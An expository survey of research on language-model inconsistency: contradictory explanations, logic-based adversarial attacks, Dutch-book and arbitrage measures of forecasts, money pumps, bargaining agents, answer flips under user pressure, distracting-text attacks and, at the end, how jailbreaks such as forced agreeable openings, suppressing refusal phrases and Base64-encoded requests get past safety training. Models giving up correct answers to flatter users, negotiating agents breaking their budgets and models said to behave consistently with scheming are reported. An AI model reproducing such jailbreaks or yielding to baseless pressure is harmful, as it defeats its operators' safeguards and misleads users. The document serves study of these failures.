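Given a premise about a man snowboarding, the model explained one decision with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search began from 9,824 test examples and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 usable pairs and a success rate of roughly 4.5%. That is low, but three attempts by hand found no contradictions. The search also misses contradictions phrased in other words, because it requires an exact match.

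A contradictory pair of explanations doesn't show what went wrong. One explanation may misdescribe how the model reached its decision, or the model may have reasoned badly in one of the two cases and described that reasoning accurately. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that is asked two questions about one picture and notices a dog in it only when answering the first. Both explanations would then accurately describe a faulty process.

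*LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) uses rules of propositional logic to create new examples whose right answers are known. It starts with pairs in which a premise p implies a hypothesis h. One rule, modus tollens, turns each pair into a new premise, "If p then h, and not h", and a new hypothesis, "not p". For example, if a man in a salon drape is getting a haircut, then a man is getting a haircut, so if no man is getting a haircut, no man in a salon drape is getting one. The conclusion follows whatever p and h are, so "implied" is the right label. GPT-3 wrote the negated sentences, and when one of the researchers checked 500 of them, about 98% were correct.

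On pairs from SNLI, a standard collection of such sentences, the modus tollens attack succeeded 96.3% of the time against ChatGPT and 50.6% against GPT-4. Averaged across all the attacks, the success rate against GPT-4 was 20.0% on SNLI and 41.4% on MNLI, a more varied collection. The success rate tended to rise with the number of negations. Some of the rebuilt sentences are so awkward that a person might get them wrong too, and Nakamura and colleagues report no human results for comparison. The attack that simply negated the hypothesis rarely worked on most of the models. It is the closest to a test of self-contradiction, because it is the only one whose right label depends on the original pair. The others mainly reveal difficulty with formal logic. Fine-tuning a smaller model on about 9,000 attack examples cut the success rate against it from 56.1% to 0.7% without reducing its accuracy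 on ordinary pairs, though the test used the same kinds of attack as the training.

*Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on language models trained on puzzles that list facts and rules in plain English and ask whether a statement follows. The attacker, LAVA, can negate the question, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule that leads to the same fact. These changes can alter the right answer, so LAVA also makes them to a formal version of the puzzle, and a symbolic solver, a program that applies the rules of logic exactly, recomputes the answer each time. LAVA learns which changes fool the model from the model's output probabilities, without access to its internals.

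Two older attacks that swap words for synonyms show why the solver matters. They appeared to succeed 81% and 84% of the time, but the rates fell to 22% and 10% when the solver recomputed the right answers, because many of the edits had changed what followed from the puzzle. For example, a rule about "smart" people no longer applies to someone whose description has been changed to "intelligent". LAVA's attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time against a model that solved 99.3% of ordinary puzzles, and nearly half the time when LAVA could choose the best of 16 attempts. More than 80% of its successful attacks also worked on other models of the same family.

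Puzzles with longer proofs were easier to attack. LAVA succeeded on 19.3% of puzzles whose proof used one sentence and 47.4% of those whose proof used three or more. In a common failure, LAVA deleted a fact that a long proof depended on, and the model kept giving the old answer. A rule that began "If Fiona is round and Dave is big" could also mislead the model, apparently because it treated "Dave is big" as a fact. Gaskell and colleagues infer that the model was taking shortcuts, but they think these played a minor role, since otherwise the attacks would have worked more often.

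### From a contradiction to a sure profit

A trader sells a system two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if an event happens and the other pays a dollar if it doesn't, so the trader keeps 20 cents either way. If the prices were 40 cents each, the trader would instead buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect a dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that, for any finite set of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when no single probability distribution matches all the stated probabilities.

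The theorem also covers contradictions that don't show up in any pair of answers. For example, the three judges' reports of a difference cannot all be true. If each judge is 90% sure, a trader can sell tickets on all three reports at 90 cents each and collect $2.70. The trader pays out at most $2.00, so he keeps at least 70 cents. Selling tickets on only two of the reports would not guarantee a profit.

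Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, bᵢ the trader's stake on it, with negative stakes for bets against the event, and Mᵢⱼ equal to 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

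The inner minimum is the trader's profit in the worst outcome, and the limit on b caps the total stake at one dollar. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the best bets. The profit they guarantee equals the smallest d for which the stated probabilities can be made coherent by moving each by at most d. For the two tickets at 60 cents it is 0.10, since moving both prices to 50 cents removes the contradiction. For the three judges it is about 0.23.

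The researchers asked 15 models, including several released in 2026, for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's return the next day, one per session. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave a 40.00% chance that the return would be negative by no more than one standard deviation, a 38.33% chance that it would be positive by less than one, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the first two figures add up to 78.33%. Splitting one dollar of stake equally among three bets at these probabilities guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents.

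On average, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Randomness was not the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions, since it gave identical answers on all five passes 95% of the time. An outsider could significantly raise the guaranteed profit with a note irrelevant to the stock, such as one about the requester's morning coffee or their phone's battery level. The most harmful notes raised it about tenfold. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one query almost eliminated the guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on these forecasts, so the profits measure only incoherence.

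Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a more cautious dealer. Their system quotes its probabilities as a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer whose price moves against the trader with every trade. If a trader moves the price of an event from p to p′, the reward is log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability p and a complement with probability q, it comes to

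V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

When both probabilities are 0.6, V = −2 log(2√0.24), or about 0.041. The trader sells about 0.41 of a ticket on each side, which pushes both prices down to 0.5. The sales bring in 44.6 cents, and the trader pays out 40.5 cents when the event is settled. The profit is about 4 cents instead of 20 because the price falls as the trader sells. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The V of 0.041 here is about four times that threshold.

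The metric gives more weight to contradictions near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same 0.1 as 0.5 and 0.6, but their V is about 0.057. The 0.89 implies that the other probability should be 0.11, so an answer of 0.01 misjudges the odds badly. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation test on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

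### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

The prices the trader moves the market to are themselves forecasts, and they score better than the originals in every possible outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) therefore describes the arbitrage metric as the improvement that an adversary could guarantee in the worst case. In the example, replacing 60% and 60% with 50% and 50% raises the forecaster's total logarithmic score by 0.041 whether or not the event happens. Contradictory forecasts are therefore always less accurate, taken together, than they could have been.

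Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, for which lower is better. Across the forecasters they tested, the average arbitrage violation had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on prediction-market questions and 0.49 on questions drawn from news articles. The correlation varied by rule. For violations of the conditional probability rule, it was 0.92 on market questions. For negation violations, it was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

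Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and the Brier score across their 15 models. But the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of almost 100. Some of the models may also have learned the outcomes in training, which could make them seem more accurate than they are.

These correlations probably partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to do better on both measures. Training for one doesn't reliably improve the other. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on forecasting. Its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, but those for negation rose by 46%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that removed some of its own contradictions, but it didn't reliably become more accurate.

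A system can also be consistent without being informative. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and paraphrase tests perfectly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found a related problem when comparing models of different sizes. Some of the larger models' apparent gain in coherence was an increase in degenerate confidence, and the measure of exploitability could not separate the two.

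### Preferences that go in circles

A system that chooses between options can contradict itself without stating any probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to exchange what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is offered, and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. This is called a money pump, and it can continue until the agent refuses a trade or runs out of money.

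Language models make choices that no single ranking explains. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for strong stochastic transitivity. This rule requires an agent that chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, to choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Every combination of model and dataset in the study violated the rule significantly, and random noise around a single ranking could not account for the violations.

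That result doesn't show that a trader could run a money pump. An agent that chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time breaks the rule, but its majority choices still rank A first and C last. They form a cycle only if the agent violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested this weaker rule and a second theory of transitive choice on several Llama models' choices between gambles. Violations were uncommon, and seven of the eleven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Cycles that a trader could exploit may therefore be much rarer than the 2026 result suggests, at least for simple gambles.

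A trader may be able to exploit an agent that chooses partly at random, even if the agent's preferences contain no cycle. If an agent picks A over B four times in five and is offered the exchange often enough, it will eventually pay a cent to swap A for B, and then probably another cent to swap back. Whoever writes the list of options may have a further advantage. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of their options but could be swayed by economically irrelevant features of the list.

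### Agents that buy and sell

The evidence on agents that handle money comes mostly from bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of real products, including cars, electronics and houses. They gave the seller's agent the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent a budget, and told each to get the best price within its limits. As sellers, most models earned about 9.6 times as much in total as GPT-3.5, the weakest, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was buying, while changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was selling.

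Some agents also acted against their instructions. Buyers exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and sellers accepted less than the goods had cost. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions told them to seek the lowest price. A seller who could guess the budget from the buyer's behaviour might exploit that pattern. In this experiment, however, the sellers were only trying to bargain well, and nobody had told them to look for contradictions.

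A trial with real goods had a similar result. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment kept secret from the participants, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with the stronger model got better outcomes, and according to The Decoder, those with the weaker one did not realise that they were losing out. The trial was small, and the results are the company's own account.

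These studies show that a weaker agent can lose money to a stronger one, but not that contradictions caused the losses, since even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can bargain badly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more deliberate strategy, in which one agent identifies a flaw in another and designs its approach to exploit it. It describes this as most viable when one side has better information or greater ability. None of these sources documents an adversary finding a contradiction in a language-model agent and using it to make a guaranteed profit.

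### What a trader needs besides a contradiction

A trader can profit from a contradiction only if the system acts on its answers. A chatbot that tells one person an event is 60% likely to happen and tells another it is 60% likely not to happen has misled at least one of them, but it has made no bet that a trader could exploit. The system must also act on enough of its answers, since even the simplest Dutch book takes two bets, and a money pump takes at least three exchanges to return the agent to where it started. A system that keeps a record of its earlier trades, or compares each new price with those it has already quoted, can refuse the trade that would guarantee it a loss.

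The trader must also see the answers, or infer them from which bets the system accepts and rejects, and be free to take either side of a bet. The tickets must settle on the same terms. If one pays out on an official announcement and the other on a newspaper report, both could pay, and the profit is no longer guaranteed.

Finally, the profit has to exceed the cost of trading. If a dealer charged a fee of half a cent on every dollar staked, it would wipe out the average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B but leave more than 19 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The dealer who values both tickets at 60 cents could also protect itself, without resolving the contradiction, by refusing to pay more than 50 cents for a ticket. The trader could then collect no more than a dollar for the pair and would have to pay a dollar out.

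## Can pressure or irrelevant text make a language model abandon a correct answer?

A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one after an adversarial input. If the input contains no new evidence, the correct answer stays the same, so a flip breaks a consistency rule. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when the user said that most people disagreed. The model could read its first answer while it gave the second, unlike a forecaster that answers related questions in separate sessions.

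When a user who claims to be an expert disagrees, the model has some reason for doubt. But if the model is 95% sure of its answer (odds of 19 to 1), then by Bayes' rule its confidence should fall below 50% only if the user is more than 19 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. In the experiments, the testers send the objection whether the answer is right or wrong, so it carries no evidence.

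### The FlipFlop experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten language models answer classification questions on subjects such as science, law and logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged each answer with one of five fixed messages. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. Across 67,640 conversations, the models on average changed their answers 46% of the time and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes.

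The wording of the challenge mattered a lot. "Are you sure?" flipped 24.8% of correct answers, but the same question after "I don't think so" flipped 54.4%. Laban and colleagues conclude that posing as an authority works well, but their figures suggest that most of the effect came from the disagreement, because the rate was lower, at 43.9%, when the user also claimed to have a PhD in linguistics.

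These models date from 2023 or earlier, and they differed widely. GPT-4 abandoned 10.4% of its correct answers, while Claude 1.3 abandoned 59.9%.

### Eight rounds of pressure

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 700 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, the model received eight follow-up messages in random order. The user asked whether it was sure, told it to think again, suggested a specific wrong answer, expressed hurt feelings, insulted it, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed, and pretended to agree with it while naming a wrong answer.

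The table compares the models with GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. The share of conversations with a flip is calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | First answer correct | Correct under pressure | Conversations with a flip | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% | 1.780 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 4.8% | 1.795 |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 6.5% | 1.772 |
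| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14.2% | 1.797 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16.1% | 1.755 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13.2% | 1.766 |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20.3% | 1.746 |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 78.1% | 91.3% | not reported | 1.693 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40.4% | 1.727 |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52.3% | 1.675 |

The second column of percentages covers only the questions that a model first answered correctly. Claude 4.5 had the best first answers but was the least stable afterwards. It gave the right answer 86.3% of the time under pressure, but gave a wrong answer at least once in more than half of its conversations. The share of conversations with a wrong answer matters more to a user who can keep trying and needs only one. GPT-5.2 flipped in more than twice the share of conversations that its predecessor, GPT-5.1, did.

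The last column is position-weighted consistency, a score that Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, introduced to distinguish early flips from late ones. Let sᵢ be 1 if the model gives the correct answer in round i and 0 if it doesn't, counting the rounds from 0. The score is

f = Σᵢ sᵢ γⁱ, with γ between 0 and ½.

With γ = 0.4, the first round has a weight of 1, the second 0.4, the third 0.16 and the eighth about 0.0016. A model that is right in all eight rounds scores 1.666. A model that is wrong only in the last round scores 1.664, while one that is wrong only in the first scores 0.666, although both have an average accuracy of 87.5%.

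The weighting can also give odd results. A model that is right in the first round and wrong in the other seven scores 1.000, which beats a model that is wrong only in the first round. This holds for any permitted γ, because the weights of all the later rounds add up to less than 1. In the table, DeepSeek-R1 has a higher weighted score than GPT-4o despite a lower average accuracy, because its accuracy was 98.3% in the first round and fell to 86.3% by the eighth. Eight of the nine reasoning models, all but Claude 4.5, had significantly higher weighted scores than GPT-4o.

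### How and why the models gave way

Li and colleagues sorted the conversations by the pattern of right and wrong answers. After flipping to a wrong answer, the model sometimes returned to the correct one in the next round, sometimes took longer, and sometimes never did. In other conversations, it flipped only in the last two rounds, flipped twice, or changed back and forth at least three times. Delayed recovery, in which the model is wrong for at least two rounds and then returns to the correct answer, was the most common of these patterns for every model and accounted for 566 of the 1,108 conversations with a flip.

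Once a model has switched to a wrong answer, the next "Are you sure?" challenges that wrong answer. A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects would therefore sometimes return to the right one by accident, so a recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the model has recognized its mistake.

The researchers attributed half of the failures to self-doubt, in which a model gives way to simple questioning, or social conformity, in which it defers to claims of expertise, consensus or agreement. This is limited evidence about the models, because the categories depend on the type of follow-up, and these two cover five of the eight types. The total of 1,347 failures also counts 239 conversations twice, because the researchers list every conversation with repeated changes again under "reasoning fatigue". Without the double count, self-doubt and social conformity account for 61% of the conversations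 in which a model changed its answer, close to the 62.5% expected if all eight follow-ups worked equally well.

The models had different weaknesses. Grok-4.1 flipped in 92 conversations, and in 44 of them it adopted the wrong answer that the user suggested. Claude 4.5 was particularly sensitive to the claim that most people disagreed. An adversary who wants a particular wrong answer does better to suggest it than to object vaguely, because a vague objection may make the model choose some other wrong option.

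The test has no control in which the user repeats the question without pressure, so chance may account for some of the flips, especially in the models that rarely flipped.

*Firm or Fickle?* had found earlier that applying pressure by repeating one message hardly changed most models' accuracy, but a mixture of messages caused sharp drops in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Max. It also found that telling GPT-4o its user was friendly lowered its average accuracy over the follow-up rounds to 64%, from 71% when it was told nothing about the user.

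### The time to the first flip

An average over eight rounds doesn't show when a model is most likely to abandon a correct answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied this in *Time-to-Inconsistency* using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to model how long patients live after a diagnosis. They modelled how long a conversation runs before the model's first wrong answer. Their data covered 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and used the same eight kinds of follow-up.

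The hazard h(t) is the probability that a model flips in round t, given that it has not flipped before. The probability that it gets through the first t rounds without a flip is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Suppose one model has a hazard of 10% in every round. After eight rounds, 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its conversations contain no flip. A second model has a hazard of 50% in the first round and 2% in each later one, which leaves 0.5 × 0.98⁷, also 43%. But after only two rounds, the first model has flipped in 19% of conversations and the second in 51%. Survival analysis also accounts for conversations that end without a flip, counting them as lasting at least eight rounds without assuming that the model would never have flipped.

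The study found that the risk of a flip was much higher when the meaning changed abruptly from one user message to the next. It measured this change by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the two lists. Because the follow-ups were fixed texts, a large change also indicates which two messages were used, so the abruptness may matter less than what the messages contained.

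The study also reports that cumulative change, the sum of all these differences so far, protected the models, multiplying the estimated time to the first flip by 1.4 to 2.6. But longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, so their length may explain the higher totals. The study also found that conversations in the top quarter of cumulative change had a median of 4.2 rounds before the first flip, while low-risk conversations lasted about eight. This conflicts with the reported protective effect, and the paper does not reconcile the two results.

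The researchers then used their model to predict flips within the next two rounds. They tested it on 140 held-out recorded conversations, 88 of which contained a flip. It raised an alarm before the first flip in 76% of those 88, typically two rounds ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the other 52. Nobody has shown that such a warning would help a language model keep its answer.

### A stubborn model would score perfectly

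A model that ignored everything the user said would score perfectly on all these measures, because the tests include only questions that it first answered correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge in *Firm or Fickle?* that an ideal model should also correct itself when it is wrong, but they did not test this. In the 2026 study, several models were more accurate under pressure than on their first answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the models used the extra rounds to correct errors. The figures can't show that, because accuracy under pressure was calculated only on questions that a model first got right.

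FlipFlop is the only one of these studies that also measured changes to wrong answers. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, so they were at least somewhat selective when challenged. Accuracy still fell because most first answers were correct. GPT-4 started with 88.4% of its answers right and changed 10.4% of those, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could raise accuracy by at most 3.5 points, even if every new answer was correct. These figures imply a net loss of at least 5.7 points, and the measured loss was 6.4.

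Ranking models only by how often they abandon correct answers can also put them in the wrong order. PaLM-bison, a Google model, did slightly better than GPT-4 on this measure, flipping 9.7% of its correct answers compared with 10.4%. But it changed only 12.5% of its wrong answers, less than half GPT-4's rate, so it kept its mistakes nearly as often as its correct answers.

A fuller test would count how many wrong answers become right, since a model may replace one mistake with another. It would also include users who object for a good reason, such as an arithmetic error in the model's answer. A reliable model should change its answer in response to valid objections but not unfounded ones.

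### Irrelevant text

An adversary can also add distracting text to the question before the model answers. Robin Jia and Percy Liang popularized this kind of attack in 2017 by adding misleading sentences to the passages in a reading-comprehension test without changing the correct answers. Testers ask the same question with and without the extra text, so the contradiction is between answers from two separate conversations.

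Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that could be added to any maths problem to make a model answer it wrongly. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so they attacked a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and tested whether the successful attacks also worked on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. A second model kept proposing additions to a problem until V3 got it wrong or 20 attempts had failed. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, and 114 of those attacks also appeared to work on R1. People who checked the successful attacks on R1 found that only 60% of the altered problems still had the same meaning.

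The researchers took three sentences from these attacks that could be added to any problem: a piece of advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question about whether the answer might be near a particular number. They tested the sentences on 225 new problems. R1's reported error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the rate for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8.0%, about 2.8 times its normal rate.

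The threefold increase for R1 probably overstates the effect, because the 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to an error. If R1's error rate on a single attempt is 1.5%, three independent attempts without any added text would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Individually, the suggested number doubled R1's error rate and the advice about saving raised it by a factor of 1.7, but the sentence about cats appears to have had no effect on R1. The cat sentence raised the smaller model's error rate by a factor of only 1.24, although the paper's summary says it more than doubles the chance of an error. The suggested number, which affected R1 most, was also the most relevant of the three additions, since it works much like a user suggesting a wrong answer.

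The added sentences also made many answers longer. R1's answers grew to more than one and a half times their original length in 28.0% of cases and more than doubled in 16.2%. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26.4% and 9.9%. Some of this may be chance, because a reasoning model's answers to the same problem vary in length. If the effect is real, an adversary can slow a service down and raise its costs even when every answer is correct. *MSCR* (2025) tested twelve models on maths problems with a single word changed and also reports lower accuracy and longer answers. Replacing a word can change the correct answer too, as the attacks on logic puzzles showed, so the accuracy result depends on how well the altered problems were checked.

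Irrelevant text that looks relevant does more damage. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and a second version of each with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that seems relevant but doesn't affect the solution. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain their answers. They were right 58.7% of the time on the original problems. The added passage lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4.

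The wrong answers were hard to recognise from the responses alone. Models repeated the same answer across the five attempts about as often as they did without the passage, and their answers still usually followed from their stated reasoning. They rated the altered problems as easier than the originals. Repeating the altered question would therefore seldom expose the error, but comparing the answer with the model's answer to the original problem often would. This is a single-author preprint, and Akimitsu has not released the problems publicly, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't readily judge whether the added passages are irrelevant. A language model marked the answers, though a second one agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

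### Does longer reasoning help?

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model grounds for defending its answer, but the eight-round test doesn't show whether it makes models more stable. Most of the reasoning models were more stable than GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o is also older and answered fewer questions correctly to begin with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general improvement. Two reasoning models, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged lower accuracy under pressure than GPT-4o. Longer reasoning also didn't make confidence a reliable sign of correctness, and a defence that relied on confidence failed.

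Akimitsu compared models that reason by default with models without a reasoning mode and found no detectable difference in how much accuracy they lost to the irrelevant passage. But when they failed, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models wavered between answers. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points overall but did not reduce the accuracy lost to the passage. If writing out the steps helped a model notice that the passage was irrelevant, asking for an explanation should have helped more when the passage was present.

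An attacker can also exploit a model's reasoning. *Seirênes* (2026) trained one model to write misleading hints for maths problems that another model had to solve. The hints typically begin with a valid or familiar step and then add a false one, for example by treating a fact about one part of a figure as true of the whole. They also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not involved in the training. To reject a false hint, a solver has to check each step rather than continue from a promising start.

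None of these studies gave the same model different amounts of reasoning time and measured how often it changed its answer. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that reasoning models as a group resist empty objections better than GPT-4o did, but have shown no comparable advantage against distracting text.

### Weakness of will

Philosophers since Aristotle have called acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) applies this idea to language models. On this view, a model expresses its general judgement when someone asks it a plain question, but an immediate cue in the conversation can pull its response away from that judgement. The contradiction is then a lapse of self-control, which can be explained without assuming a hidden goal.

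Yang tested this with 132 simple questions about facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. If a model answered a question correctly, Yang asked it again in other words, again after about 250 tokens of filler text, and again with a temptation. The temptation was a claim that many people give a different answer, a wrong option in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question that denied the right answer. The rewording and the filler serve as controls of a kind the eight-round test lacks.

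Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, repeated its correct answer at least 99% of the time after rewording or filler, but only 83% to 88% of the time when the prompt tempted it to change that answer. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 99% to between 94% and 96%, a difference of only a handful of questions. Larger models better resisted claims about what many people say, but did slightly worse on the leading questions. Yang calls the measure preliminary and "way too simplistic", and the questions were too easy to show much about stronger models.

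Yang also asked eleven leading models whether the best course of action was scheming, meaning secretly pursuing another agenda while appearing to cooperate. All of them rejected it, although several had behaved in ways consistent with scheming in earlier tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Yang takes this as a strong sign of akrasia, or weakness of will. But a model that was scheming would also have reason to reject scheming when asked, so we can't tell from the answers whether the cause is akrasia or deception.

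Calling this akrasia also requires evidence that the model still holds its general judgement when it gives in. An akratic person makes the worse choice while still believing the other is better. When Claude 4.5 switched from Mars to Venus, it wrote that it should reconsider because most people held a different view. That looks more like a change of judgement than a failure to act on one. A model that wrote "Mars" in its private reasoning and then answered "Venus" would be a clearer case. Yang's test compares only final answers, so it can't distinguish a changed judgement from a failure to act on one.

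## How do jailbreaks and injected instructions make a model act against its own rules?

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. GPT-4, for example, refused to say what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question came with extra instructions about how to reply. Both prompts contain the same request, so a consistent policy would treat them alike, and some researchers train models to do this.

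A jailbroken answer may be accurate, in which case its only fault is that it breaks the model's own rules. The model applies those rules to one wording of a request but not to another, and an attacker needs to find only one wording that works.

### Two ways that safety training fails

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work and used them to design new attacks. Their attacker had black-box access through a chat window and could not edit earlier messages or change the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions.

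The first explanation is called competing objectives. Training rewards a chatbot for predicting text well, following instructions and staying safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack asks the model to begin its reply with cheerful words of agreement. The model complies because the request looks harmless. In ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the model goes on to answer.

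A common form of training shows how this can happen. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward for giving reply y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and KL measures how far π has moved from π₀. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose that π₀ would refuse a plain request one time in ten, and that refusing earns 4β more reward than answering. Training then raises the chance of a refusal to about 86%. If π₀ would refuse only one time in a thousand after words of agreement, the same reward raises the chance to only about 5%. Wei and colleagues point out that the objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, contains such a penalty for moving away from the original model.

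The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training covers, so it can understand some kinds of request that it has never learned to refuse. For example, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When Wei and colleagues used Base64 to encode 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, GPT-4 answered 34% of them, compared with 3% in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

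To check the first explanation, the researchers changed one detail of an attack at a time. The words of agreement worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, but replacing them with a plain greeting cut this to 6%. Another attack, which ruled out the usual phrases of refusal, worked on 25%, and reversing its rules cut this to zero. With 32 requests, these differences amount to five and eight requests. The combined attacks were much stronger, and one worked on 94%. At least one of the 28 attacks worked on every request, against both GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

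Claude 1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role play. It had apparently learned to avoid this form of prompt, much as KataGo learned to resist particular ring shapes.

Later studies have refined the two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) relates them to the domains of language that each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined because its safety training included nothing like the combination, and reports experiments that support this. But combining attacks can also increase the pressure to comply, so a successful combination doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

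Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between aims lies in the training objective and each new ability creates new kinds of request that safety training must cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

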